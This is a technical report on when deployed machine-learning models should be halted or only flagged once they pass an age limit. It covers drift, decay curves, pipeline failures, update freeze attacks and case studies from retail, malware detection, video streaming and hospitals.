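# Age limits on deployed machine-learning models: when to halt and when to keep running on an old model

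## What the age of a deployed model is, and what a limit on it does

An age limit on a machine-learning model is a rule that triggers an automatic response once the model passes a set age, such as alerting an engineer or no longer acting on the model's answers. Engineers consider such limits because a model can go out of date and still produce answers at the usual speed and in the usual format, with nothing in them to show that the model is old.

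Zinkevich's *Rules of Machine Learning*, Google's guide to machine-learning engineering, describes a model as a statistical representation of a prediction task. Engineers train the model on examples, each pairing a situation with its correct answer (the label), and then use it to predict answers that aren't yet known.

### One model and its nightly retraining

Suppose a supermarket chain uses a model to order bread. Every evening, the model uses each shop's recent sales, the weekday, the weather forecast and the current promotions to predict how many loaves the shop will sell. A short formula turns the prediction into an order. The system's *policy* is the whole rule that determines what it does from what it observes. Most of this policy was learned from data, but the chain wrote the formula by hand.

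*Training* is the computation that fits the model's internal numbers, its parameters, to past sales. It produces a file that the live system can load. Each saved version of that file is a *snapshot*, and *deployment* puts a snapshot into live use. Because shoppers' habits change, the chain retrains the model every night with one more day of sales. A *refresh* happens when a snapshot trained on newer data passes its checks and replaces the live one.

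Large operators take longer to put a trained model into use. Meta's *Model Freshness Systems at Scale* (2025) describes how the company updates its recommendation models. In 2021 and 2022 a service published a full snapshot every few hours, a control system notified the serving machines around the world in stages, and each machine stopped answering requests while it loaded the new file. An update took three to six hours to arrive. Since 2024 the company has streamed individual pieces of a model as they change, which cuts the delay to about a minute. Full snapshots are riskier, so 10% of the machines run each new one for 15 minutes before the rest load it.

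### The clocks that "age" can mean

Suppose the bread model takes three days to go from its newest sales data to deployment. The newest sales in one snapshot date from day 0, training ends on day 1, validation on held-back data ends on day 2, and the snapshot goes live on day 3. A new run starts every night, so several are under way at once. If no later snapshot arrives, the model has four ages on day 10: 10 days since its newest data, 9 since training ended, 8 since validation ended, and 7 since it went live.

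| Clock starts at | Day | Age on day 10 | What can reset the clock without a real refresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest training data | 0 | 10 days | A few new records from one shop while the other feeds are down |
| End of training | 1 | 9 days | A rerun on the same old data |
| Last validation | 2 | 8 days | A repeat test of the same snapshot |
| Deployment | 3 | 7 days | A reinstallation, or a return to an older snapshot |

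A seven-day limit therefore takes effect on day 7 if counted from the data and on day 10 if counted from deployment. This difference matters more when the limit is short. Even when everything works, each snapshot of the bread model goes live with three-day-old data and leaves service a day later, so its data is always three to four days old. A two-day limit on data age would stop a healthy system permanently, while a two-day limit counted from deployment would let the data become five days old.

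In this report, *model age* means the time since the newest data the model trained on, unless another event is named. That is close to published usage. *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) defines age as the time since a model last trained on then-current data. In its experiments the training data ran up to the simulated deployment date, so age was the same whether counted from the newest data, training or deployment. Google's online machine-learning course recommends tracking the time since the model was "retrained on new data", so retraining on old files would not reset the count.

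The validation clock is weaker evidence than it seems, even though the recency of the test makes it look like the best of the four. Breck, Cai and colleagues point out in *The ML Test Score*, a checklist drawn from Google's production systems, that validation data are always older than the live inputs, so the test only estimates quality in use.

Some models have no single age. Meta found that many of its recommendation models work well with a mixture of old and new parameters. The parameters that represent individual items benefit from immediate updates, but other parts can wait tens of minutes. To give such a model one age, an operator has to choose a convention, such as the age of its oldest important part.

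### Old models, old inputs and old predictions

A young model can still work from old information. Meta (2024) lists the freshness of model snapshots and the freshness of features (the inputs a model reads) as separate problems in keeping its advertising models reliable. If the bread model reads its promotions from a table that stopped updating in spring, last night's snapshot will order for offers that ended months ago. Zinkevich reports that a table used by the Google Play app store had gone six months without an update, and refreshing it raised the install rate by 2%. Retraining every night does not fix the problem, because the new model adjusts to the frozen table and performance decays slowly instead of collapsing. Breck and colleagues advise monitoring the age of such tables separately.

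Predictions can also be old. A system may run its model each time it needs a prediction, or it may compute predictions in advance and store them. If the chain computes a week of orders every Sunday, then by Friday it is acting on five-day-old predictions, even if the model that made them is new. Checking the model's age doesn't detect either problem.

### Age and staleness

*Staleness* is the loss of performance caused by changes in the world since the training data were collected, though usage varies. Breck and colleagues call a model stale when the pipeline (the chain of programs that gathers data, trains, tests and deploys) fails to deliver sufficiently up-to-date models, which is close to defining staleness by age. In *PipeSim*, a simulator for such pipelines, Rausch, Hummer and Muthusamy (2020) use the word to mean a decrease in predictive performance over time. The second sense is more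 useful here because it leaves open whether an old model performs worse.

A model does not necessarily get worse with age. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023) points out that if the distribution of the data stays the same, retraining yields the same model and gains nothing. Studer, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *Towards CRISP-ML(Q)*, a process guide for machine-learning projects, contrast stock-market data, which change constantly, with the appearance of elephants, which will hardly change over the next few years.

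A model becomes stale with age because of *drift*, a change in the joint distribution p(X, y) between two dates, where X is the inputs and y is the outcome. The change may be in p(X) alone, as when there are more rainy days but customers buy the same things on a rainy day as before. Or p(y | X) may change, so that people now want sourdough on the same weekday in the same weather. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) uses the customary names, covariate shift for a change in the inputs and real concept drift for a change in the relation between inputs and outcome. The difference matters in practice because an operator can detect a change in the inputs without knowing any outcomes, as *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) notes.

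The pace of drift decides how good a proxy age is:

- **Gradual drift** spreads over a period. *Evolving Machine Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (2025), a survey, gives the example of fraudsters who adapt their methods over months and slowly wear down a fraud detector. Here each extra week of age does tend to cost something. (Many authors separate a slow mixing of old and new patterns, which they call gradual, from one pattern that slides continuously, which they call incremental.)
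- **Sudden drift** happens at a moment. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) cites the change in consumer behaviour at the onset of COVID-19. A bread model with one-day-old data can be badly stale the next morning, and its age gives no hint of it.
- **Seasonal drift** returns. If the chain trains only on recent weeks, a snapshot saved last December may order better in Christmas week than the one from last night, so performance can improve with age for a while.

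Vela and colleagues tested the link between model age and performance. They trained four standard types of model on 32 datasets from weather, hospital operations, airlines and finance, chosen to contain no abrupt changes, and compared each model's error at later dates with its error at training time. Performance degraded in 91% of the 128 combinations of model type and dataset, but how it degraded varied widely. Some models' errors stayed virtually unchanged for several years. One neural network was accurate for a year and then failed abruptly, while a linear model on the same data stayed accurate throughout.

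The 91% figure needs careful interpretation, because a model's error can also rise when the later period is harder to predict, in which case a new model would do badly too. Testing old and new models on the same period controls for this. A *decay curve* plots performance against model age, with all models tested on the same period. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026), a study of clinical prediction, takes this approach with models that predict suicide attempts. It measures the relative loss of a model from some years earlier against a contemporary one, with both tested on the same year's patients.

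Operators have reported both steady and declining performance in deployed models. *LAVA* (2024) describes a model for predicting how long virtual machines will run that stayed accurate for several months after deployment, though its operators still consider retraining about once a month necessary to keep accuracy high. *Maturity Framework for Enhancing Machine Learning Quality* (2025) reports that reviewers at Booking.com found production systems with no scheduled retraining and compared them with simple baselines in live experiments. The systems had beaten baselines at launch, but in most of these experiments the baseline did at least as well.

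### How retraining stops without anyone noticing

Frequent retraining can keep a deployed model from going stale as long as the runs take place and their results reach the live system, neither of which is guaranteed. An engineer interviewed for *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022) said his team retrained daily so that they would not have to worry much about staleness. However, *Production Machine Learning Pipelines* (2021), which examined 3,000 production pipelines over four months, found many training runs that neither deployed a model nor helped a later run.

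In the bread example, an expired password might prevent the nightly job from reading most of the sales data. The job then either stops, or trains on the data it can still read and produces a poor snapshot, which validation rejects. Either way, no new snapshot goes out, and the live machines keep using the one they have.

Everyone has followed good practice so far. In *A Practical Guide to Maintaining Machine Learning in Production*, Yan recommends that the pipeline break and release nothing when a model fails validation, since a stale model in production is better than a misbehaving one. Zinkevich adds that a problem with a model not yet in service calls for an e-mail, whereas a problem that users can see may justify paging someone. So an e-mail goes out, but it may go unread because the engineer who would have read it has changed teams or because forty similar messages arrive every night.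 The orders still appear on time each evening, in plausible numbers, and response times and error counts are normal. Almeida, writing on the engineering blog of the bank Nubank, observes that drift and broken features raise no software exceptions even when the predictions are probably garbage. Each shop throws away a little more bread than it used to but has no reason to suspect the model.

Most published cases of the same pattern involve inputs. *Towards Observability for Production Machine Learning Pipelines* (2021) describes a user-feature pipeline that had not run successfully for weeks before a monitoring tool exposed the problem. During that time, the columns had been filling up with missing values. At Booking.com, three teams each owned part of a system for recommending departure airports, but no team owned all of it. When the model lost one of its data sources, it began to return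 the most popular airport in the dataset.

Failures in machine-learning systems usually have mundane causes. McGlohon (2021), in slides for a conference of reliability engineers, cites a review of 15 years of outage reports on such systems, in which 30% of the failures were classed as inherent to machine learning and 40% as inherent to distributed systems in general. Retraining by hand can fail for a different reason. Breck and colleagues warn that if one engineer retrains a model once or twice a year and then leaves, the team may be unable to repeat the process, even from careful written instructions.

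Model age exposes all these failures because the model gets a day older each day, whatever the cause. To find the cause, Breck and colleagues and Google's course both recommend measuring age at every stage of the pipeline. For example, if the newest sales file is one day old and the newest trained snapshot is two days old, but the newest validated snapshot is ten days old, the flow has stopped at validation.

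### What happens at the limit

A *soft limit* is an age at which the system alerts people or reduces the model's authority while it keeps running. The chain might page an engineer when the data behind the bread model are seven days old, and from then on require a manager's approval for any order that differs from last week's by more than a fifth. A *hard limit* is an age, perhaps 21 days, at which the system stops acting on the model.

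To *halt* is to stop acting on the model's output, whether or not anything else takes over. The computers may keep running, and the model may keep producing predictions for engineers to inspect. The *fallback* is whatever controls the system after a halt: fixed rules, a simpler model or a person. For bread, it could be an order equal to last week's sales on the same weekday. Studer and colleagues also list returning to a previous version of the model as an option after a faulty update. That helps when a new snapshot is bad, but usually not when a model has reached its age limit, because the previous version is even older.

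A *false halt* is a halt triggered by age when the old model was still better than the fallback. The old model is compared with the fallback because a fresh model is assumed to be unavailable. Suppose a fresh bread model would misjudge sales by 8% on average, the 21-day-old model misjudges them by 11%, and the fallback, last week's sales, misjudges them by 15%. The old model is stale, but halting it would be a mistake because the chain's forecasts would be less accurate on average until a refresh arrived. If the old model's error had risen to 18%, halting it at the same age would have been right.

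Lowering the age limit reduces how long a system can act on a model that has become worse than the fallback, but it also causes more false halts, some of them only because a training run was late. The right limit depends on how fast the model decays, how good the fallback is and how quickly people can restore the refresh process, all of which vary between systems.

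## Deciding whether a system needs an age limit

An operator considering an age limit has to decide whether it would catch bad models that other checks miss or catch late. If it would, the operator must also decide whether the system should stop using an over-age model or only alert someone. Most of the four main arguments for a limit support an alert more clearly than a halt.

### Age is available before accuracy

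A program can work out a model's age at any moment, but the operator can't measure its accuracy without outcomes, which may take a long time to arrive. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) calls the wait between a decision and its outcome the blind period. In card fraud it lasts days or weeks, until customers report charges they didn't make. In clinical prediction it can last months or years. One engineer interviewed for *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (Shankar, Garcia and colleagues, 2024) said feedback always came at least two weeks late, so a fault noticed today might be two weeks old.

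*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tested what such delays do to an accuracy check. The simulation degraded a mental-health classifier over 20 steps, with an alarm set to go off when precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct) fell by more than 5%. With immediate outcomes, the alarm went off soon after the decline began. With outcomes a week late, it lagged by several steps, and with outcomes a month late, it never went off. That last result is largely due to the simulation's design, because a month took up 18 of the 20 steps and left the alarm almost no data. Still, even a good accuracy check can't detect a decline until the outcomes arrive.

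The weakness of this argument is that a number can be available early and still be uninformative. An operator who learns that a model is 40 days old learns nothing about its accuracy unless past data show how much accuracy models usually lose in 40 days.

### Age checks can survive failures in accuracy monitoring

To check accuracy, a system has to log its predictions, collect the outcomes and match each outcome to the right prediction. *Towards Observability for Production Machine Learning Pipelines* points out that this is hard to do at scale. Some of the machinery involved also feeds the training pipeline. If the supermarket chain's sales feed breaks, the system can neither retrain the model nor calculate forecast errors, because both require the same sales data. An alarm set to go off when the error exceeds 12% then can't go off, because there is no new error to check. An age check still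 works because it needs only a clock and the date stored with the snapshot.

This is a good argument for running the age check on the machine that serves the model, separately from the pipeline. It is a weaker argument for checking age in particular, because the chain could get much of the same protection by treating a missing error figure as an alarm. That alternative doesn't work where outcomes normally take a year to arrive, because the error figure is then usually missing.

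Some operators use substitutes for the missing outcomes. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes a project that uses a language model to extract diagnoses from radiology reports and compares them with an imaging model's predictions. The review notes that the extracted diagnoses may be wrong. Such substitutes also add components that can fail.

### A limit puts pressure on people to repair the pipeline

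A halt is harder to ignore than an alert. Shankar and colleagues list muting alerts among the bad habits that came up in their interviews. But if a halt forces shop managers to work out their own bread orders, someone senior will ask why, and the stalled pipeline will get attention.

This is plausible, but it is a guess about how people behave. The halt also hurts the shops first, though they did nothing wrong. And a team under pressure can raise the limit from 21 days to 60 much faster than it can repair a pipeline.

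Sometimes a team can't retrain an outdated model right away. A practitioner interviewed for *Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems* (2023) recalled that early in the COVID-19 pandemic, her team knew the data had changed but had to wait until they had enough new data to train on. Halting the old model might have been right if it had become worse than the fallback, but would not have made a new model available any sooner.

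Escalation provides some of the same pressure with less disruption, because the model keeps running. An alert can go to the engineer on day 7, the engineer's manager on day 10 and the head of purchasing on day 14. Breck and colleagues recommend an alert once a model reaches a problematic age, and leave the response to the engineers.

### Expiry exposes an attacker who withholds updates

In a *freeze attack*, an attacker who controls the connection between a device and its update server keeps sending the device files it has already received, so the device never detects that newer ones exist. The attacker wants the old version to stay in use because its weaknesses are known. Researchers described the attack for ordinary software, but it could apply to models too. A fraud ring that has learned what an old fraud detector misses would gain from keeping payment terminals on that version.

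Digital signatures don't prevent old files from being replayed, because the files are genuine and their signatures are valid. Version numbers don't prevent it either. A device can refuse a version older than its own, but a replayed file has the same version number as the device's current file, which is also what the device receives when no update has been released.

The Update Framework, an open specification for secure software updates, deals with the problem through expiry dates:

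1. The publisher keeps a small signed file, the timestamp file, that identifies the current list of releases. An automated process signs it again at frequent intervals, each time with a new expiry date.
2. A device looking for updates records the time, downloads the timestamp file, and checks its signature and version number.
3. The device compares the file's expiry date with the recorded time. If the file has expired, the device discards it, abandons the update and reports a possible freeze attack.

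Suppose each timestamp file is valid for one day. An attacker can replay today's file until it expires but can't make tomorrow's without the publisher's key, so they can hide new releases for at most a day. The Update Framework's *Security* page states the general principle that trust should expire if nobody renews it.

Expiry lets the device detect that something is wrong, but the attacker can keep blocking the connection, so the update still doesn't arrive. The specification leaves the response to the application, and the installed software keeps running unless the application stops it. This supports an alert rather than a hard limit, which may even help the attacker. For example, if payment terminals drop their fraud detector after 30 days and fall back on a cruder rule, anyone who can block updates for that long can switch the detector off.

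The expiry date applies to the statement about which release is current, so the release itself can be any age. Three-year-old software passes the check if a recent statement confirms that nothing newer exists. A limit on model age can't distinguish a model with no successor from one whose successor an attacker is holding back. An operator worried mainly about tampering should use expiring statements and may not need to limit the model's age.

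### Objections to age limits

A model's age is often a poor guide to its quality. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, write that every clinical model has an expiration date, usually an implicit one. Their examples suggest that the date depends on what the model is used for. EuroSCORE predicts the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. At the start of a study of British and Irish operations from 2001 to 2011, its average predicted risk was 5.6% and actual mortality was 4.1%. By the end, it predicted almost three times the actual mortality, 7.6% against 2.8%. But it still ranked patients by risk about as well as before. Its c-statistic, the probability that a patient who died had received a higher predicted risk than one who survived, stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no systematic decline. A hospital could have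 kept using the old model to decide which patients to watch most closely, but not to tell patients their risk of dying.

An operator should set an age limit separately for each use of a model, based on the model's measured decay in that use. If operators derived limits from the retraining schedule instead, many would not reflect decay, because these schedules are often arbitrary. None of the engineers interviewed by Shankar and colleagues reported a scientific procedure for choosing how often to retrain, and one described the choice as "finger to the wind". If a model reaches a limit of three missed retraining runs, the pipeline is late. That is a good reason to alert an engineer, but it doesn't show whether the model has become worse than the fallback.

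Sudden drift is a more serious problem, since it can ruin even a day-old model. *Distribution Shift in Airline Customer Behavior during COVID-19* (2021) describes a deployed model that predicted whether customers would buy add-ons to their flights. Its performance was 75% in training and 50% in testing, and one of its inputs had been shifting since the pandemic began. An age limit doesn't protect against this kind of drift, and a dashboard that shows a young model in green may make matters worse by reassuring people. The operator needs other checks and a way to halt the model by hand when the world has obviously changed. The age limit is still useful against stalled pipelines.

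Another objection is that false alarms teach people to ignore the check. The best figures on false alarms come from drift detectors, which compare recent inputs with a reference sample. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, ran five of them for 30 simulated days in which nothing changed. With 50 records in each day's batch, the population stability index, a common choice in finance, raised an alarm on all 30 days. With 150 records it raised one on about 12 days, and with 200 on fewer than 2.

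An age check has no sampling noise of this kind. If it goes off too often, the limit is usually too close to the model's normal age. The data behind the bread model are three to four days old when no runs have been missed, and each missed run adds a day. A five-day limit would go off after one missed run, while a seven-day limit would go off after three in a row.

The last objection is that a false halt loses whatever benefit the old model still provided, which is why a soft limit is often the better choice. But average error isn't always the right thing to compare. Suppose the 21-day-old bread model has a 90% chance of misjudging sales by 8% and a 10% chance of misjudging them by 38%, and there is no recent sales data to show which. Its expected error is 11%, compared with a dependable 15% from using last week's sales as the forecast. The chain should probably keep the model and accept the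 occasional bad week. A hospital choosing drug doses might prefer the dependable 15%, because a very large error can do harm that many small improvements don't make up for.

### Drift detection and accuracy checks as alternatives

An age limit competes with two checks that look more directly at what has changed. Drift detection on inputs needs no outcomes. The population stability index, for example, sorts the values of one input into bins and computes

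PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) · ln(qᵢ / pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of the reference data in bin i and qᵢ is the share of recent data. It is zero when the shares match, and operators commonly set the alarm at 0.2. The formula also explains Singh's false alarms. With 50 records in ten bins, each bin should hold about five, so chance alone can move the shares a long way.

In the same experiment, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, raised a false alarm on less than one day in 30 and caught up to 90% of the days with strong drift. Maximum mean discrepancy, which compares many inputs at once, rarely raised a false alarm but missed almost all the real drift. The study was small and used one dataset, with drift in a single input. The days without drift were random samples from the reference data, whereas real inputs vary by weekday and season, so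 live systems would probably have more false alarms.

A detector can also correctly flag a change that doesn't matter. *Interpretable Model Drift Detection* (2025) points out that a shift in the data need not make the model much worse. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) proposes a method meant to flag only harmful shifts. In theory, the method keeps the rate of false alarms on harmless shifts close to a level the operator chooses.

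The opposite error, missing a real change, is harder to fix. If the relation between inputs and outcomes changes but the inputs don't, a detector that monitors only inputs can't detect it. Solozobov demonstrated this with about 590,000 online transactions, training a simple fraud model on the first month and monitoring its inputs, scores and confidence for the next five. When he added noise to three inputs, the monitors detected it every month. When he left the inputs alone and relabelled more and more fraud as legitimate, the readings were identical to those with no change, because nothing the monitors measured had changed. Since the design guaranteed this result, the experiment doesn't show how often such changes happen in practice, though fraudsters have a reason to make their transactions look normal.

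Accuracy checks can catch both kinds of change, but only once outcomes arrive, and even then they can mislead. *Rethinking Streaming Machine Learning Evaluation* (2022) simulated a case in which only 10% of predictions received an outcome, each after a random delay, and the measured accuracy curve differed from the true one. Live accuracy can also swing widely without the model getting worse, for instance when the mix of cases changes.

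### Ad clicks and loan defaults

How much an age limit adds to these checks depends largely on how fast outcomes arrive. Consider a model that predicts clicks on advertisements. Most people who click do so within minutes, and the system records the click automatically, so an accuracy check can catch a bad model within hours, whatever made it bad. Drift detection is less useful because new campaigns change the inputs every day, often harmlessly.

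The accuracy check still has gaps. If the click log fails, the check either has no data or counts every advertisement as unclicked and raises a false alarm. It can also miss slow decay if the team compares each week only with the week before. An alert on model age partly covers both gaps, because it shows that refreshes have stopped. A hard age limit adds little, because the operator can measure directly whether the old model still beats the fallback.

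Loan default is at the other extreme. A lender that predicts whether borrowers will default within 12 months can't fully score its model's predictions until a year after making them. It also never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. In other fields, companies can hire people to label cases sooner, and one company in Shankar and colleagues' study paid freelancers to label about 20 examples a day. A lender can't do this because the outcome it needs to label hasn't happened yet. It can watch for missed first payments, but these are only an early hint.

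The delay also affects the age limit, because the newest loans with a full year of outcomes are a year old. Even a new model's data is therefore 12 months old, and a six-month limit would halt every model the lender could build. If the lender retrains each quarter and takes a month to validate, the model's data will be 13 to 16 months old in normal operation, and a 20-month limit would halt the model only after two missed refreshes.

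*DriftSurf* (2020) uses lending to illustrate a sudden change. The COVID-19 lockdowns left millions of people temporarily out of work, with more debt and smaller savings. A model from before the lockdown would rate them as bad risks, although their difficulties might be temporary. An input detector would pick up the rise in debt once enough applications had come in, but not whether debt still indicated the same risk. The accuracy check would take up to a year to show that, and the age limit would not detect the change at all.

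| Check | Ad clicks | Loan default | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model age | Available at once | Available at once, but a new model is already a year old | Sudden changes at any age |
| Input drift | Hours, with frequent harmless alarms | Days or weeks, once enough people have applied | Changes in how inputs relate to outcomes |
| Accuracy | Minutes to hours | About a year | Anything too recent to have outcomes |

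The lender therefore has more reason than the advertiser to care about model age, but it isn't obvious that it should halt at the limit, because it would also have to wait a year to learn how well its fallback performs. Until then, it would have to use old loans to compare how models of different ages and the fallback rules would have done on the same borrowers.

### When to halt and when to alert

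A hard limit is worth having if the following conditions all hold:

- Past data suggest that by some age the model usually does worse than the fallback, or that it has a real chance of errors too large to accept.
- Outcomes arrive too late for an accuracy check to prevent the harm, or the accuracy check is likely to fail along with retraining.
- The operator can't count on a person to judge the case in time, as with devices that are out of contact for weeks.
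- Nobody can profit by blocking updates until the system halts, or the fallback is strong enough that it doesn't matter.

If someone competent can respond before much harm is done, an alert is better than an automatic halt, because that person can find out why the refreshes stopped and compare the old model with the fallback. An alert is also enough when outcomes are known quickly, when the model has barely decayed in tests on past data, or when there is no acceptable fallback. Almost any system that retrains on a schedule should have an alert, since building one takes very little work.

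Models without a schedule may not even need an alert. *Is it time to retrain your machine learning model?*, a guide from Evidently AI, which sells monitoring software, gives the example of a model that recognises road signs. The signs barely change, and the risk comes from dark or noisy images, which a model of any age can get wrong. A yearly review of the model's errors would help more than an age limit.

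## Measuring how fast a model loses value as it ages

A hard age limit is useful only if the model tends to perform worse than its fallback by some age. An operator can test this on past data by building a decay curve, which plots how much worse a model of each age performs than a new one on the same cases.

### How to build a decay curve

For the bread model, the procedure could run as follows:

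1. Pick a test period for which all the outcomes are known, such as last December.
2. Pick several earlier dates at which the training data could have ended, such as the last days of August, September, October and November. Train one model for each date, with the same program and the same length of sales history.
3. Run every model on the same December days and measure its error.
4. Subtract the newest model's error from each of the others. Plotted against age, the differences are the decay curve for December.
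5. Repeat this for other test periods and average the differences at each age.

Suppose the chain gets these average errors:

| Training data end in | Tested in September | October | November | December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | 8% | 8.5% | 9.5% | 13% |
| September | | 8% | 9% | 12% |
| October | | | 8.5% | 11.5% |
| November | | | | 11% |

Reading down a column gives the decay curve. In December, a model one month older than the newest has 0.5 points more error, a model two months older has 1 point more, and a model three months older has 2 points more. The top row follows the August model through the autumn, when its error rises by 5 points. Most of that rise occurs because December is harder to predict, not because the model is older. Even the newest model's error is 11% that month.

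In symbols, let E(s, t) be the error in month t of a model that was new in month s. Then

E(s, t) − E(s, s) = [E(t, t) − E(s, s)] + [E(s, t) − E(t, t)].

The left side is what a team sees when it follows one model. The first bracket is the change in difficulty between the two months, and the second is the decay. For the August model, difficulty accounts for 3 of the 5 points lost and decay for the other 2. A team that blamed age for all 5 points would expect a refresh to recover them, but it would recover only 2. An unusually easy month can instead hide real decay.

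Vela and colleagues followed models forward in this way, but they started 20,000 simulated deployments on random dates. This averages out the effect of any single hard month, but it doesn't remove a steady trend. If flight delays become harder to predict every year, later tests are always harder, and a model's error rises even if the model hasn't decayed.

If the older models train on less history, the curve will reflect the quantity of data as well as age, so Vela and colleagues gave every model exactly one year. Each model should also use only the data the operator had at the time, without corrections and outcomes that arrived later. The newest model in the test should be as old as a fresh model is when it goes live, which is three days for bread. Otherwise the curve will overstate what a refresh can gain. Running the fallback on the same test cases takes little extra work, and the operator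 will need its result to turn the curve into a limit.

Language models need a different version of the test, because few operators can afford to train one for every past date. An operator can instead collect questions whose answers changed after the old model's training data ended, and ask both the old model and a newer one. For programming, the questions could be tasks that use a software library released after that date, and the operator can run the code to see whether it works. Comparing the two models' scores helps separate the effect of age from the difficulty of the questions. To measure how much retrieval (looking up documents and adding them to the question) helps, the operator runs the old model again with current documents. Suppose the old model answers 40% of the questions correctly on its own and 70% with documents, while the newer model answers 80% on its own. Retrieval has then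 closed three quarters of the gap. The test should also include questions about older facts, since irrelevant documents could make those answers worse.

### Malware detectors, flight searches and virtual machines

Malware detectors are likely to lose value quickly, because malware authors test their files against current detectors and change whatever gets caught. In *Counteracting Concept Drift by Learning with Future Malware Predictions* (2024), Bošanský, Hospodková and colleagues used Windows files that the antivirus company Avast received between July and December 2019, about 10,000 malicious and 10,000 clean ones a day. They trained a neural network on each four-week window and tested it on all later weeks, with the alarm threshold set to flag about one clean file in 1,000.

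In test weeks in October, models trained in July and early August detected 60–75% of the malware, while models trained on September data detected more than 95%. The older models therefore missed at least five times as much malware. Both groups were tested on the same files, so a harder test period can't explain the gap.

The decline wasn't steady, though. In a test week at the end of November, even old models detected more than 80% of the malware. Older kinds of malware may have come back into circulation, or that week's files may have been easier for every model.

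The experiment also shows that a new model is an imperfect reference. On a second, public dataset sorted by month, Bošanský and colleagues compared each newly trained detector with one that had also trained on some files from the test month, which no real operator could do. The new detector was about 5 points behind at first and more than 12 by October 2018. A decay curve leaves out this loss because it starts from the newest model an operator can have.

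Repeat tests of this kind on a detector should also measure false alarms. A threshold chosen on old data can flag more clean files later, and a detector that flags more of everything will catch more malware. The Avast team checked this for newly trained models and found false-alarm rates close to the target in most periods. An old model needs the same check because its detection rate is hard to interpret without its false-alarm rate.

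Air fares change quickly for commercial reasons. *Learning Cheap and Novel Flight Itineraries* (Karamshuk and Matthews, 2018) describes a model used by the travel search company Skyscanner to predict when combining tickets from two airlines will cost less than an ordinary return ticket, so that the company requests only the prices likely to be useful. The model is scored by the area under a curve (AUC) that plots the share of cheap combinations found against the share of prices requested. Over six days, a model trained once lost an average of 0.3% in AUC per day, and a model retrained daily outperformed it.

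A decay curve is only informative about ages that the test included, so six days of data can't support a forecast months ahead. The model scored about 80% and a simple ranking by popularity about 52%. If the model kept losing 0.3% a day, it would sink to the level of the simple ranking in three or four months. But the loss might level off once the fares in the training data had all changed, or it might speed up around a holiday.

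Retraining every day also had a drawback. About 12% of the model's rules (this airline on this route, for example) dropped out from one day to the next, so a user might not find an offer they had seen the day before. Skyscanner responded by keeping each day's rules for one more day. A curve based on accuracy alone doesn't include such drawbacks.

Google's virtual-machine model decays much more slowly, staying accurate for months. The company builds it into its scheduling software and could replace it weekly. *LAVA* attributes the model's eventual decline to customers bringing new kinds of work and existing work changing its behaviour. The scheduler also makes new predictions while a machine runs. The model's F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) for spotting machines that will last more than a week is 0.8 when the machine is created and passes 0.9 once it has run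 for 40% of its lifetime. This fresh evidence might also make an old model's mistakes less severe, although *LAVA* doesn't test that.

### Old and new models in a live video service

Testing old models on stored data works for malware because a detector's verdict doesn't change the file. It works less well when the model's decisions affect what happens next. For example, a video service chooses a picture quality for each chunk of about two seconds, and the video stalls if the quality is too high for the connection. The stored data contain the result of the quality the service chose, but not what would have happened with a different one.

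Puffer, a research website that streams live television, avoids this problem by randomly assigning viewers to different methods of choosing video quality. One method uses a neural network to predict how long each chunk of video will take to arrive, and the researchers retrained it every day on the previous 14 days of viewing. *Learning in situ* (2019) describes a trial of whether daily retraining was necessary. From 7 to 30 August 2019, viewers got either the version retrained daily or one last trained in February, March, April or May. All five versions ran during the same weeks, so the trial was a live equivalent of one column in the bread table.

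The researchers detected no significant difference between any of the versions, even between February's and the one retrained daily, and called their daily retraining overkill. But each version had only 106 to 131 days of viewing, so a model that stalled 10% more because of its age could easily have gone unnoticed. Even with 1.75 years of viewing per method, the uncertainty about the share of time spent stalled was between ±10% and ±17%. If uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, as it usually does, it would have been roughly ±22% to ±42% in the August trial. A disastrous increase in stalling would still have been noticed, because just 39 days of viewing were enough to show that a cruder version of the predictor stalled three to nine times as much.

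Using later data from the same site, *On Sample Selection for Continual Learning* (Dietmüller, Jacob and Vanbever, 2024) compared daily retraining with never retraining over almost 900 days. Retraining improved picture quality by 0.17% and cut stalling by 4.17% on average, a benefit far too small for the August trial to detect. But in some months the retrained model stalled half as much as the old one, and in others twice as much.

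Dietmüller and colleagues argue that the retraining was at fault, though another reading is that the internet barely changed in ways that matter for video. The retraining drew its examples at random, and since most viewing sessions are alike, the model saw few of the rare situations in which video stalls. The researchers built a system that keeps unusual examples and retrains only when the stored collection has changed enough. Over nine months on Puffer, it retrained seven times, and video stalled 14% less than with the never-retrained model, with 0.13% lower picture quality.

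This result makes any decay curve harder to interpret. A flat curve may mean that the world is stable and the old model can stay, or that the training program fails to learn from what has changed. In the second case, the operator is losing performance at every age and should improve the training. The 14% gain may not all come from newer data, because better-chosen examples might also have helped a model trained only once. To separate the two effects, the trial would need to include a model trained on old data alone with the new selection method.

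### Hospital models and the two ways they age

The closest example of a standard decay curve comes from intensive care in Hong Kong's public hospitals. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* describes ten models for predicting deaths, each trained on patients from a different year between 2008 and 2017 and all tested on patients from 2018. The c-statistic was 0.852 for the 2008 model and 0.878 for the 2017 model, so the model that was nine years older scored less than 0.03 lower. The 2013 model scored highest, at 0.881. Its lead over the 2017 model is small enough to be chance, and some years may have had more patients or better records.

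The c-statistic measures only how well a model ranks patients. A risk model also has to be *calibrated*, meaning that about 5% of the patients given a 5% risk should have the outcome. EuroSCORE, the heart-surgery model described earlier, lost its calibration while still ranking patients well. This can happen because doubling every prediction leaves the order unchanged. Models often lose calibration this way as treatment improves, because they keep predicting the death rates of the years they were trained on.

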